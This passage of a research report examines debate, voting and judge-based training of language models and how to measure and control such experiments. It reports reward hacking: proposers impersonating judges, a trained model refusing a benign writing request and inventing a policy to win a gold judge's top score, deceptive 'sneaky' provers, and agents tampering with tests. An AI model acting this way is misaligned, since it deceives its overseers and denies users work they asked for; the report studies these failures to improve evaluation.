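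When the researchers replaced the majority labels with the answer key, first answers averaged 49.1% accuracy after DPO training, slightly worse than with the majority labels. If most of the gain came from learning which answers were correct, the key would probably have worked better. The gain may come partly from learning to finish and format an answer, which either set of labels would reward. But the two versions probably had different amounts of training data, because the key produces no training pair when all the solutions are wrong, whereas a vote still can.

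### Agreement, format and brevity

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, also train on the answer that emerges from a discussion, but they use GRPO and a reward with three parts:

reward = 2 × (matches the group's answer) + 0.5 × (correct format) + 0.5 × *e*^(−length ÷ 120)

Length is measured in tokens, so a 100-token response earns about 0.22 for brevity and a 200-token response earns about 0.09. These amounts are small next to the 2 points for agreement, but when all eight sampled responses match the group's answer and have the right format, their rewards differ only by length. GRPO then scales these small differences up to full-sized advantages, so it trains the model to be brief on questions where it already agrees with the group.

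After training, six models were on average 8.92 points more accurate on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, than before. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 42.0% to 55.9%, and the largest, with 14 billion, from 71.8% to 78.9%. The trained model answering alone was also 2.38 points more accurate than three untrained copies in discussion, which is useful in practice because one answer takes much less computation than a discussion. Neither comparison includes a model trained on a plain vote over the same number of answers, so neither shows how much the discussion contributed.

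Some of the gain came from questions that needed no discussion. For three of the models, Srivastava and colleagues compared training on all the questions with training only on those where the copies critiqued each other. Accuracy rose by another 4.4 points on average when training also included the questions on which the copies agreed immediately, although this also gave the models more questions to learn from.

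Discussion also led small models to abandon correct answers for confidently stated wrong ones, at an average rate of more than 28% with an ordinary prompt. A prompt that made each copy look for errors and justify any change of answer reduced the rate on GSM-Plus from 28% to 13%. A second round of discussion and training added little accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

### Discussion with an answer key

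An answer key removes the risk of reinforcing a shared error. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one throughout its method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL). The model writes eight solutions to a problem. In the more successful version, the trainer picks one solution for each of the two most common answers, presents the pair as a disagreement, and samples four or eight further responses. Every response, including the original eight solutions, earns +1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if not.

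The baseline is ordinary answer-key training on first answers. The table averages accuracy over four mathematics tests, with the baseline first and SDRL second.

| Model | One copy answering alone | Five copies after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.8% → 32.3% | 33.6% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.1% → 52.4% | 52.9% → 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% → 56.3% | 53.6% → 61.6% |

This is a stronger baseline than an untrained model, and the gains for a single copy are much smaller than those reported for MACA. These gains may also come partly from extra training. Both arms ran for 200 steps, but for the two larger models, SDRL could add 1,024 discussion responses to the usual 2,048 first answers at each step.

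Liu and colleagues tested this with a shorter run of the 4-billion-parameter model. At 125 steps, SDRL used up to 384,000 responses, slightly fewer than the baseline's 410,000. After discussion, five copies of the SDRL model still scored higher than five copies of the baseline, at 55.8% compared with 52.9%. But when the five copies voted on their first answers, SDRL scored 51.8% and the baseline 52.8%. The shorter run therefore gives no sign that training on discussion improved first answers more efficiently than ordinary training, though the one-point difference is small and no figure is reported for a single copy.

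### Helpful and deceptive provers

Players with opposing goals can also train on problems with known answers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this approach, developed at OpenAI. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong ones that it accepts. The three take turns training, so the verifier keeps training on new deceptive solutions.

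The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People also checked solutions under time pressure. As training went on, they became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Both the clear writing and the deception therefore carried over to people, although training had targeted only a small model. In the terms used earlier, both *T* and *F* rose for human checkers.

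The reward may also reduce accuracy somewhat. A correct solution that the small verifier cannot follow earns less, so the reward pushes the helpful prover toward simple methods even when a more advanced one would be right more often. Training on the answer key alone avoids this pressure, but it doesn't reward the model for writing solutions that others can check.

This game is closer to debate training than group discussion, because the provers have to persuade a weaker model. But its training uses known answers to reward the helpful prover for correct solutions and to teach the verifier to resist the sneaky prover. Debate training relies on the critic and the judge alone to separate correct solutions from wrong ones.

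In games with fixed rules, the rules determine the winner, so a player cannot win by convincing a judge with a false argument. *SPIRAL* (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, uses self-play on zero-sum games to encourage reasoning in language models. If such games improve reasoning, that would support using competition in training, but it would not show whether competition still helps when a fallible judge picks the winner.

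### Agreement as a rival to the judge

Methods that use an answer key cannot show whether a judge's verdict is a good enough substitute for one. Agreement training is more relevant to that question because it needs no key either, so it competes directly with debate training on mathematics. Kenton and colleagues already sampled several solutions to each question when they trained the proposer. They could have rewarded whichever final answer was most common, without a critic or a judge. If this method had matched debate's peak of 74.7%, debate would have had little to offer on such problems.

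The two rewards would probably fail in different ways. If a vote counts only final answers, a model would gain nothing by writing a false endorsement in the judge's voice. But a model rewarded for matching its own current majority answer could earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. MACA avoids this within each round by fixing the labels before training starts, though errors in those labels remain.

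Voting also requires answers that a program can match. Fifty solutions to a competition problem may contain only three different final answers, but fifty research reports will all be different, so there is no majority. A critic can still point to a mistake in a report, and a judge can decide whether the objection is sound.

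## Measuring gains on tasks without an answer key

The experiments that measure proposal accuracy use mathematics, code and puzzles, which a program can mark. But developers want debate training for tasks without an answer key, such as writing research plans. Many practical tasks combine requirements that a program can check with others that it can't. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a coding agent should write code that passes its tests and is easy to maintain, but a program can check only the first requirement.

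### Why a result from mathematics may not carry over

In the counting example, the critic objected that the proposer had counted ten numbers twice, and a judge could confirm this by listing them. Checking can also expose a false objection. When DeepMind's critic claimed that a correct solution contained a contradiction, the judge redid the algebra and found none. A critic that reports a real error therefore has an advantage over one that makes an error up.

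Suppose instead that the proposal is a plan for testing whether a tutoring program helps pupils, and the critic says that it measures success too narrowly. A critic could say this about almost any plan, and no short calculation would show whether the criticism was unfounded. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattering or merely plausible arguments. The open-model critic won by calling mathematical solutions incomplete, and it could say the same of any research plan, because every plan is incomplete in some way.

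The same difficulty would make a judge easier to fool when there is no critic, so debate's advantage over judge-only training could shrink or grow on such tasks. The mathematics results are not enough to predict which.

### A stronger judge in place of the key

Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a small proposer and judge, then measuring the results with a more powerful "gold judge" that is not used in training. The gold judge's score replaces proposal accuracy, and the training judge's score replaces the win rate.

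No one has yet published such a test of debate training, but several groups have used gold judges to study training without a critic. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge, GPT-4o mini, marked as met. The gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, scored the model every 20 training steps.

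On difficult medical questions, the gold score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues interpret the divergence between the curves and ignore the size of the gap. A gold judge that is always ten points too strict lowers its whole curve by ten points, but this constant error cannot make the curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that the gold judge's errors might change as the model's writing changes, which would distort the curve. A comparison between debate and judge-only training has the same weakness, because a bias toward a style that only one arm learns does not cancel out as a constant error does.

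One safeguard is to use several gold judges from different developers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each of which agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

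A panel can still apply the wrong standard. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model when they followed the rubric, but the untrained one when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A debate experiment that used the same rubric for training and measurement could miss such a decline.

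The same team also tested a measure that needs no outside judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the experimenter calculates how much less likely the model is to produce those same responses without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. This measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and could help a developer decide when to stop training. But it measures how well the model has learned to follow the rubric, so it cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out.

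### Meta's study of judges that reason

A gold judge can also be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It scored, from 0 to 9, responses to ordinary user requests. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

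The researchers then used the small judges to train three language models for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score them on 1,000 new requests. With judges that did not reason, the training score approached the maximum while the gold score rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

Under the reasoning judges with four and eight billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. An experimenter who saw only the two curves would have called this a success.

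Reading the outputs showed otherwise. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed. The model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, refused, claiming that a platform policy banned such writing. It then added a marker that appeared to end its response, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy forbidding exactly that request. The gold judge accepted the invented policy and gave the refusal a 9. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of this model's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about manipulative responses, and changing them further did not help.

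The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from another model, the Llama model scored 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The Llama model scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a version trained by a judge that compared pairs of responses scored 86.2%. That version added requirements the user had never stated and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real.

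The gold judge was not fully independent because the small judges were trained on its reasoning and may have picked up its blind spots. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the gold score did not keep rising. GPT-4.1 is a more independent test, but it comes from the same company as the gold judge. The study therefore does not show whether a panel of judges from several developers would have been misled by the same outputs.

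### What a gold score can show

A gold score that falls while the training score rises is good evidence of judge hacking, because the gold judge has probably detected something that the training judge missed. A rising gold score is weaker evidence of improvement, because the model may have learned to exploit errors that both judges make.

DeepMind's judge-only proposer also wrote false endorsements. If a gold judge had replaced the answer key and accepted those endorsements as true, the judge-only arm might have appeared better than debate.

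An experimenter could first test the gold judge on mathematics, where there is an answer key. Without seeing the key, the judge would score the proposer's first answers throughout training in each arm, and the experimenter would check whether the scores rose and fell with the answers' accuracy. If they didn't, the judge would be unsuitable for scoring research plans. Even if they did, the judge could still score research plans badly, so people would also need to read samples from every arm.

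### Does a better judge train a better model?

Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers takes much less compute than training a model with it, but Meta found that the two tests can give conflicting results. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
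|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's examples | 85.9 | High |

The judge with the lowest agreement here produced the highest gold scores, but the model earned them with fake refusals. A fixed set of answers contains few of the tricks a model will discover during training, so it cannot show how well a judge resists them.

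In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested how changes to a judge affect the models trained with it. They trained two small models with two judges and tested them on four sets of medical and scientific questions, which gave 16 comparisons for each change. In one change, the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. Ratings produced the better model in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge, even though that judge's measured accuracy was lower with ratings in every setting.

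Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of numeric ratings to fewer ties. A true-or-false judge gives two responses the same reward if both meet a criterion, even if one barely does. A judge that rates them 6 and 9 gives GRPO a difference to learn from.

Other changes to the judge usually moved both measures in the same direction. Asking it to assess all the criteria at once lowered its accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced the better model in only six of 16 comparisons. Accuracy on fixed answers is therefore useful for choosing a judge, but the trained model still needs to be tested.

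The conflict over ratings may be smaller than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy differently for the two formats. A true-or-false verdict had to match the majority of three stronger models, while a rating got partial credit for being close to their average. The final grader was also a model, gpt-oss-120b, which Meta's trained models had learned to fool.

### Experts with more information

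An expert who knows more than the judge can also score the proposals. For example, someone could check a long summary against the full document, or a specialist who knows how similar studies turned out could score a research plan. The experts should score only the proposer's first answer, without knowing which training arm produced it.

The main drawback is the time experts need. Suppose they compare pairs of plans, one from each arm, and prefer the debate-trained plan 55% of the time. The experimenter needs about 400 independent comparisons for that lead to be twice its standard error. At half an hour each, the comparisons would take about 200 hours.

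Experts can share the grading with models. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, the source of the difficult medical questions in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and a model can apply them to any number of responses. This is cheaper than having physicians grade every response, but it brings back the risk that the model being graded satisfies the criteria without writing a better response.

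Experts also need enough time to investigate for themselves, because the trained model misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators even when they could consult the passage.

### Answers that arrive later

Forecasting questions have no answer at the time of the debate but get one later. For example, a proposer might give the probability that a drug will pass its next trial, a critic would attack the forecast, and the judge's verdict would set the reward. After the trial, the experimenter would score the forecast against the result, which neither player can influence through persuasion.

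The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.22 for a forecast of 60%. On a single question, the worse forecast will often score better by luck. Because the expected difference is so small, it takes about 340 independent questions for the better forecaster's lead to be twice its standard error.

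Labels from forecasting questions cost little, but the experimenter has to wait for the outcomes. Questions that resolve within months may also differ from the ones developers most need help with, and forecasting a trial's result well does not show that the model could design the trial.

### Planted errors

An experimenter can also create a known answer by inserting a mistake into the material the proposer works from. For example, the experimenter could swap the labels of two columns in a data file and have the proposer write a report on the data. The share of reports that mention the swap is a form of proposal accuracy. Putting the mistake into a finished report instead would test whether the critic finds it and the judge rejects the report, but would not show whether the proposer writes better reports.

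Planted errors are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may be more obvious than natural ones. A high score is evidence only about the kinds of mistake the experimenter thought to include. The original material may also contain errors that nobody knows about.

The same idea applies to judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed in which the training judge has known biases, and uses it to study how they lead to reward hacking. Adding a critic to such a testbed would show whether debate stops the proposer from exploiting a particular bias, but again only if that bias was chosen in advance.

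### Correct answers and sound reasoning

Grading only the final answer against a key, as DeepMind did, gives full credit to wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong.

To score reasoning separately, an experimenter could take the proposals with correct final answers and have mathematicians look for invalid steps. If 75% of all proposals had correct answers and 60% had both correct answers and valid steps, a fifth of the correct answers would come from faulty reasoning. Proofs written in Lean would not need this inspection. An easier test is to change the numbers in a problem and ask again, since a faulty method is likely to fail on some versions.

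### Correct answers and honesty

Honesty is also different from accuracy. A model can honestly give a wrong answer that it believes, and it is dishonest if it falsely claims to have checked an answer, even when the answer is right. A judge's reward could encourage such claims even as the model's proposed answers become more accurate.

An experimenter can easily check some of these claims against a record of what the model did, such as a claim that it ran a program on ten test cases. The model's beliefs are harder to measure. An experimenter could ask the model for its answer and confidence in a separate conversation with no judge to persuade, then compare them with what it wrote in the debate. Differences would be a warning sign, but a dishonest model might avoid them by giving the same false answer in both places.

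Kenton and colleagues expect debate to improve a model's conduct indirectly. A coding agent that earns reward by altering the tests its program has to pass may learn more generally that results justify ignoring what the user wanted. A critic that exposed the alteration could prevent the agent from learning this. They did not test this idea, and they leave the effects on deception and flattery to future work. To test it directly, researchers could give the debate and judge-only models coding tasks with editable tests and count how often each model tampered with the tests.

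## Controls that a fair comparison needs

At its peak, debate training at Google DeepMind gave accuracy 2.1 points higher than judge-only training, and its accuracy stayed roughly level afterwards. Such a lead could come from the critic catching errors, but it could also have other causes. Almost any training can bring out ability that a model already has, slower updates can delay judge hacking, the choice of checkpoint can favour one arm, and a few training runs can differ by luck. An experimenter can test each explanation with a suitable control.

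### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialized in mathematics, with rewards that had little or no connection to correctness. In one arm, every answer had a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1, regardless of its content. The table shows how accuracy changed on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

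| What earned the reward | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching the answer key | +29.1 points |
| Matching the model's own majority answer | +27.1 |
| Matching a common wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

A coin-toss reward cannot teach a model which answers are right, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so random rewards make a correct answer less likely as often as they make it more likely. Some of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, and these were right more often than solutions in words alone, even though the model couldn't run the code. Under the coin-toss reward, the share with code rose as high as 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy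 rose from 49.4% to 64.4%.

They suggest that random rewards strengthen a model's existing tendencies through clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the current value, a token with probability 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the bias from clipping is too weak to explain the gains. They argue that random rewards harm a more accurate model less because it gives fewer wrong answers that could earn reward by chance. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

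### Remembered problems

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any problem on a test from May 2025, after the Qwen model's release. In one case, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and the correct answer, 7.

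Wu and colleagues then trained the mathematics model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards* reports a similar pattern on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ended. Training without an answer key changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and training with the key did clearly better. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

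But memory is probably not the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems with OLMo-2, whose developers publish copies from many stages of its training. They took one copy from the end of general pretraining and another from soon after a phase of more selective data began. They trained both copies on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6.

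The later copy's best run accounts for nearly all of the average gain. It went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points each. An experimenter who tried random rewards once would probably conclude that they do nothing, but with a different seed might conclude that they work almost as well as rewards based on an answer key.

Accuracy can rise in training even when the reward contains no information about the answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who survey 58 studies of faulty rewards in *Checking the Checkers*, regard the cause as unsettled. An experimenter can still use training with such a reward as a control, because every proposed explanation allows for this rise.

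### A debate with shuffled verdicts

For debate training, the best version of this control keeps the game and removes only the information in the verdicts. The proposer writes several solutions, the critic attacks them, and the judge votes as usual. The trainer then randomly shuffles the judge's rewards among the solutions to the same question, and shuffles the critiques' rewards in the same way. The rewards keep their usual size and spread, but a correct answer is no more likely than a wrong one to receive a high reward.

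This arm should keep the ordinary penalties for bad formatting. DeepMind's reward included them, and the Qwen result shows that rewarding format alone can raise accuracy. Gupta and Joshi recommend both random-reward and format-reward baselines.

If DeepMind's proposer had started at 66% and training with shuffled verdicts had raised it to 71%, only 1.6 points of judge-only training's 6.6-point gain would have come from the judge's information. Most of that gain would have nothing to do with the judge's ability to recognize correct answers. Debate would have finished 3.7 points above the shuffled-verdict result, and training with the answer key 6.3 points above it. Debate would still have recovered 45% of the gap between judge-only training and the answer key.

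Training on an uninformative reward can still improve accuracy by bringing out ability the model already has. Because both arms can benefit, this is more likely to distort the total gain than debate's lead over the other arm. It could still affect the lead if training had not fully brought out that ability in one arm. Debate also gives the model practice reading solutions and writing critiques, which might improve its own solutions even if the verdicts were useless.

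The model also needs a good prompt when it is tested before training. According to Wu and colleagues, much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it already had without a chat template, the standard formatting for conversations. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise argue that a trained model should at least beat the starting model given a good prompt. An experimenter can try several prompts on one set of questions, then use the best one to measure starting accuracy on another set.

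### Why one model family is not enough

The rewards that helped Qwen usually failed with other model families. Shao and colleagues tried eight more models and found that random and wrong-answer rewards did not improve most Llama and OLMo models, and made some worse. Chen and colleagues did find gains with Llama, so model family does not fully determine the outcome, though it clearly affects it. Yet of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

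The open-model debate experiment used a Qwen model and MATH, the source of the MATH-500 problems. Its model was a later, instruction-tuned release, and such models seem to gain less. Wu and colleagues saw only marginal gains when they trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math with the same rewards. DeepMind's starting model had only learned from example responses, which may have left more ability for any reward to bring out.

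Because DeepMind's validation problems are separate, the model can't score well on them by memorizing answers during the experiment, but its pretraining data could still have included some of these problems. This applies to all arms of the experiment, so it need not create a difference between them. Tests on new problems and with a second model family would show whether the difference between arms also appears there.

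### Slower training can look like safer training

DeepMind trained the debate arm at a quarter of the judge-only arm's learning rate because two-player training was less stable, and only about half of each debate batch trained the solutions. With the simplest kind of update, each step would therefore change the proposer's solutions about an eighth as much as in the judge-only arm. Many training algorithms rescale their updates, which makes the smaller share of the batch matter less and brings the ratio closer to a quarter.

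This could greatly delay judge hacking. In the judge-only arm, about 90% of solutions impersonated the judge or the critic when training was 30% complete. At a quarter of that pace, the proposer would need 120% of a run of the same length to reach that point, and at an eighth of the pace it would need 240%, so the run would end first in both cases. A stable judge and a long plateau could therefore mean either that the critic prevented hacking or that the proposer had not had time to learn it.

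The higher peak is some evidence that the critic did more than slow training. If slower updates only stretched the judge-only curve over time, the peak would come later but be no higher. However, smaller updates can sometimes raise a peak by themselves, because each one does less damage when the reward is wrong.

Debate's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. If the two methods differed only in pace, judge-only accuracy would have levelled off four to eight times sooner, 5% to 10% of the way through a run of the same length. A much later peak in judge-only accuracy would count against this explanation.

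In the tests with a weakened judge, training was more stable in longer games, but this could also be due to slower learning rather than better arguments. About a third of each batch trained the opening solution in the three-turn game, half in the two-turn game, and all of it without a critic, so the arms that trained the solution most slowly were also the most stable.

Kenton and colleagues do not describe a judge-only run with debate's learning rate and its halved share of solutions. In a side experiment that showed the judge two solutions at a time, they gave the ordinary baseline seven votes per solution instead of eight so that both arms used the same number of judgments. The main comparison needs a similar adjustment.

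### Three ways to match the arms

The most direct control is a judge-only arm with the same learning rate and the same number of solutions per update as the debate arm. The proposers in both arms then receive the same number of updates, of about the same size. If this judge-only arm also stays stable, the critic is not needed for stability. The arms still differ in that the critic's updates in debate also change the proposer's parameters. Giving the critic its own copy of the model would remove that difference.

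Matching runs by computation answers the more practical question of whether the compute used for a critic would be more useful elsewhere. Suppose the trainer samples eight versions of whichever turn it is training, and it trains the solution on one question and the critique on another. Together, the two questions require 9 solutions, 16 critiques and 128 judge votes, but only 8 of the solutions contribute to the proposer's update. Judge-only training also uses 8 solutions for an update, but it requires no critiques and only 64 votes.

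A fair judge-only baseline would use the compute saved by not running debates for more judge votes, longer reasoning by the judge or more varied questions. Using it for more training steps would be a poor choice, because the proposer would have longer to learn to hack the judge. The token-matched control in Arcadia Alignment's sampling test instead gave the proposer more tokens to think about each answer.

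The third approach compares the arms when their proposers have moved equally far from the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the experimenter estimates from solutions written by the trained model:

distance = average of ln(probability under trained model ÷ probability under starting model)

If a solution has a probability of one in a million under the trained model and one in a billion under the starting model, it adds ln(1,000), or 6.9, to the average. Plotting accuracy against this distance controls for the learning rate. If judge-only accuracy falls at a distance of 30 but debate accuracy does not fall at 30 or beyond, slow updates cannot explain the difference. If the debate run ends at a distance of 10, it is too short to show whether accuracy would fall at 30, and the experimenter has to train it for longer.

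Matching models by distance also has limitations. Distance increases even when a model's style changes harmlessly, and two models can move equally far in different directions. A critic might also protect the judge by giving the proposer less incentive to move, in which case matching by distance would hide some of debate's benefit. The experimenter should therefore report the distance-matched comparison alongside the one at equal updates.

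### Choosing a checkpoint

Trainers periodically save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. For each run, Kenton and colleagues averaged accuracy over short windows, chose the window where the lower end of the interval around that average was highest, and reported the accuracy from that window. This is more cautious than taking the highest single measurement, but it still uses the same answer key both to pick a checkpoint and to measure its accuracy.

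The highest of many measurements tends to overstate the true accuracy, because choosing it favors measurements with positive random error. Suppose the true accuracy is constant and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 20 independent measurements will be 0.9 points too high on average. If the standard deviation is twice as large, the highest will be 1.9 points too high on average, so noisier curves appear to have better peaks.

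Reporting the best checkpoint overstates accuracy more when the curve has a long plateau than when it has a sharp peak, because more checkpoints near the top could get a lucky measurement. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each measurement has a standard error of 0.5 points, and you choose the best of 20 checkpoints on debate's plateau but the best of only 3 near a judge-only peak. You would then overstate debate's accuracy by about 0.9 points and the judge-only accuracy by about 0.4. The difference of 0.5 points would account for about a quarter of DeepMind's lead. The real bias may well be smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints make similar mistakes. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another removes the bias.

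Peak accuracy is what each method could achieve if training always stopped at the right time. Without such stopping, the result is the final accuracy, which depends on the length of the run. Once judge-only accuracy starts to fall, an experimenter can make debate's lead as large as the decline allows by continuing to train. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the best and the final checkpoint.

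Setting the checkpoint in advance best matches the situation of a developer without an answer key. The developer could train on mathematics first, note how far the model has moved from its starting point when accuracy peaks, and stop at that distance on the new task. Researchers should test judge-only training with a stopping rule like this before concluding that debate's main advantage is its plateau. If the rule works well, the sharp peak in judge-only training is only a small disadvantage, but the plateau is worth much more if the best stopping point varies a lot between tasks.

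### Eight answers are not eight questions

Kenton and colleagues report a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. They counted the correct answers in each arm, drew 100,000 plausible values for each arm's true accuracy, and recorded how often debate's value was higher. This calculation treats every answer as independent, although answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

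The correction depends on the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, which is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between questions. If a model is right 97% of the time on 70% of the questions and 24% of the time on the rest, *ρ* is about 0.6. With *m* answers to each question, the variance of the measured accuracy is larger than it would be with independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

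design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With 8 answers per question and a *ρ* of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.6 = 5.2. A test with 1,000 questions and 8,000 answers is therefore as informative as about 1,540 independent answers (8,000 ÷ 5.2). At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 1.10 percentage points, compared with 0.48 if all 8,000 answers were independent.

Asking each question more often barely helps. Eighty answers to each of the 1,000 questions would count as about 1,650 independent answers, only 7% more than with eight answers per question. Asking 2,000 questions four times each would still produce 8,000 answers, but they would count as about 2,860 independent ones.

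DeepMind's reported intervals imply a standard error of about 0.70 points for debate's lead, so debate leads by three standard errors. If the same correction were applied with a design effect of 5.2 in both arms, the standard error would rise to 1.60 points and DeepMind's probability would fall to about 91%. DeepMind does not report *m* or *ρ*, so the true correction could be larger or smaller.

A second dependence makes debate's lead more convincing. Both arms answer the same validation questions, so a hard set lowers both scores and has much less effect on the difference between them. In the example with 1,000 questions, an unpaired comparison of two arms has a standard error of 1.56 points. If the arms' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across possible sets of questions, a paired comparison reduces this to 0.70 points. A proper analysis might therefore leave the lead about as convincing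 as DeepMind's calculation suggests, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

Resampling by question accounts for both dependences without a formula. A program draws 1,000 questions at random from a 1,000-question test, allowing repeats. For each draw, it takes all the answers to that question from every arm. It then recalculates debate's lead on the whole sample. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the leads gives an interval. The judge's acceptance rates, *T* and *F*, also need resampling by question, because a judge's mistakes cluster too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found a correlation of 0.53 between an automatic answer checker's failures across eight attempts at the same question.

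### Training runs are a sample too

Resampling the test questions shows how the result might change with a different test, but not with another training run. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different models, because the seed determines which answers the trainer samples and the order of the questions. Since the conclusion is about a training method, the number of runs matters as well as the number of answers.

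DeepMind pooled the answers from three judge-only runs and from four debate runs. If accuracy varies between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for a lead of 2.1 points extends from just above zero to about 4.1. More answers from the same seven models would not make it narrower. Even if every debate run had peaked above every judge-only run, that would happen by chance once in 35 times if the methods were equally good.

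The judge-only runs differed only in their seeds, while the debate runs also differed in their settings. Pooling the debate runs shows that debate's result does not depend on one exact setting, but the spread among them combines the effects of settings and seeds. Kenton and colleagues report that the debate runs varied about as much as the judge-only runs, which suggests that the settings made little difference within that range.

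Answer-key training was run only once because its results were expected to vary less between runs, since a program always gives the same answer the same reward. Using a program removes the noise from the judge's votes but leaves the noise from sampling answers and ordering questions. The answer-key result is part of the denominator of the gap recovered, so it should come from more than one run.

With enough runs, a program can resample both runs and questions. It draws runs at random within each arm, then questions, and recalculates the lead. Three runs are too few, because they allow only ten different combinations and the resulting interval is too narrow. Eight runs per arm would reduce the margin in the example from 2.0 points to about 1.1.

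### A full design

The experiment below combines these controls. It uses two model families, each with its own weaker judge, and sets a 1-point gain as the smallest that would justify training a critic. The proposed numbers of runs and questions should be adjusted after a small pilot study.

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Training questions | Problems that the starting model often gets wrong, with enough room to finish its reasoning |
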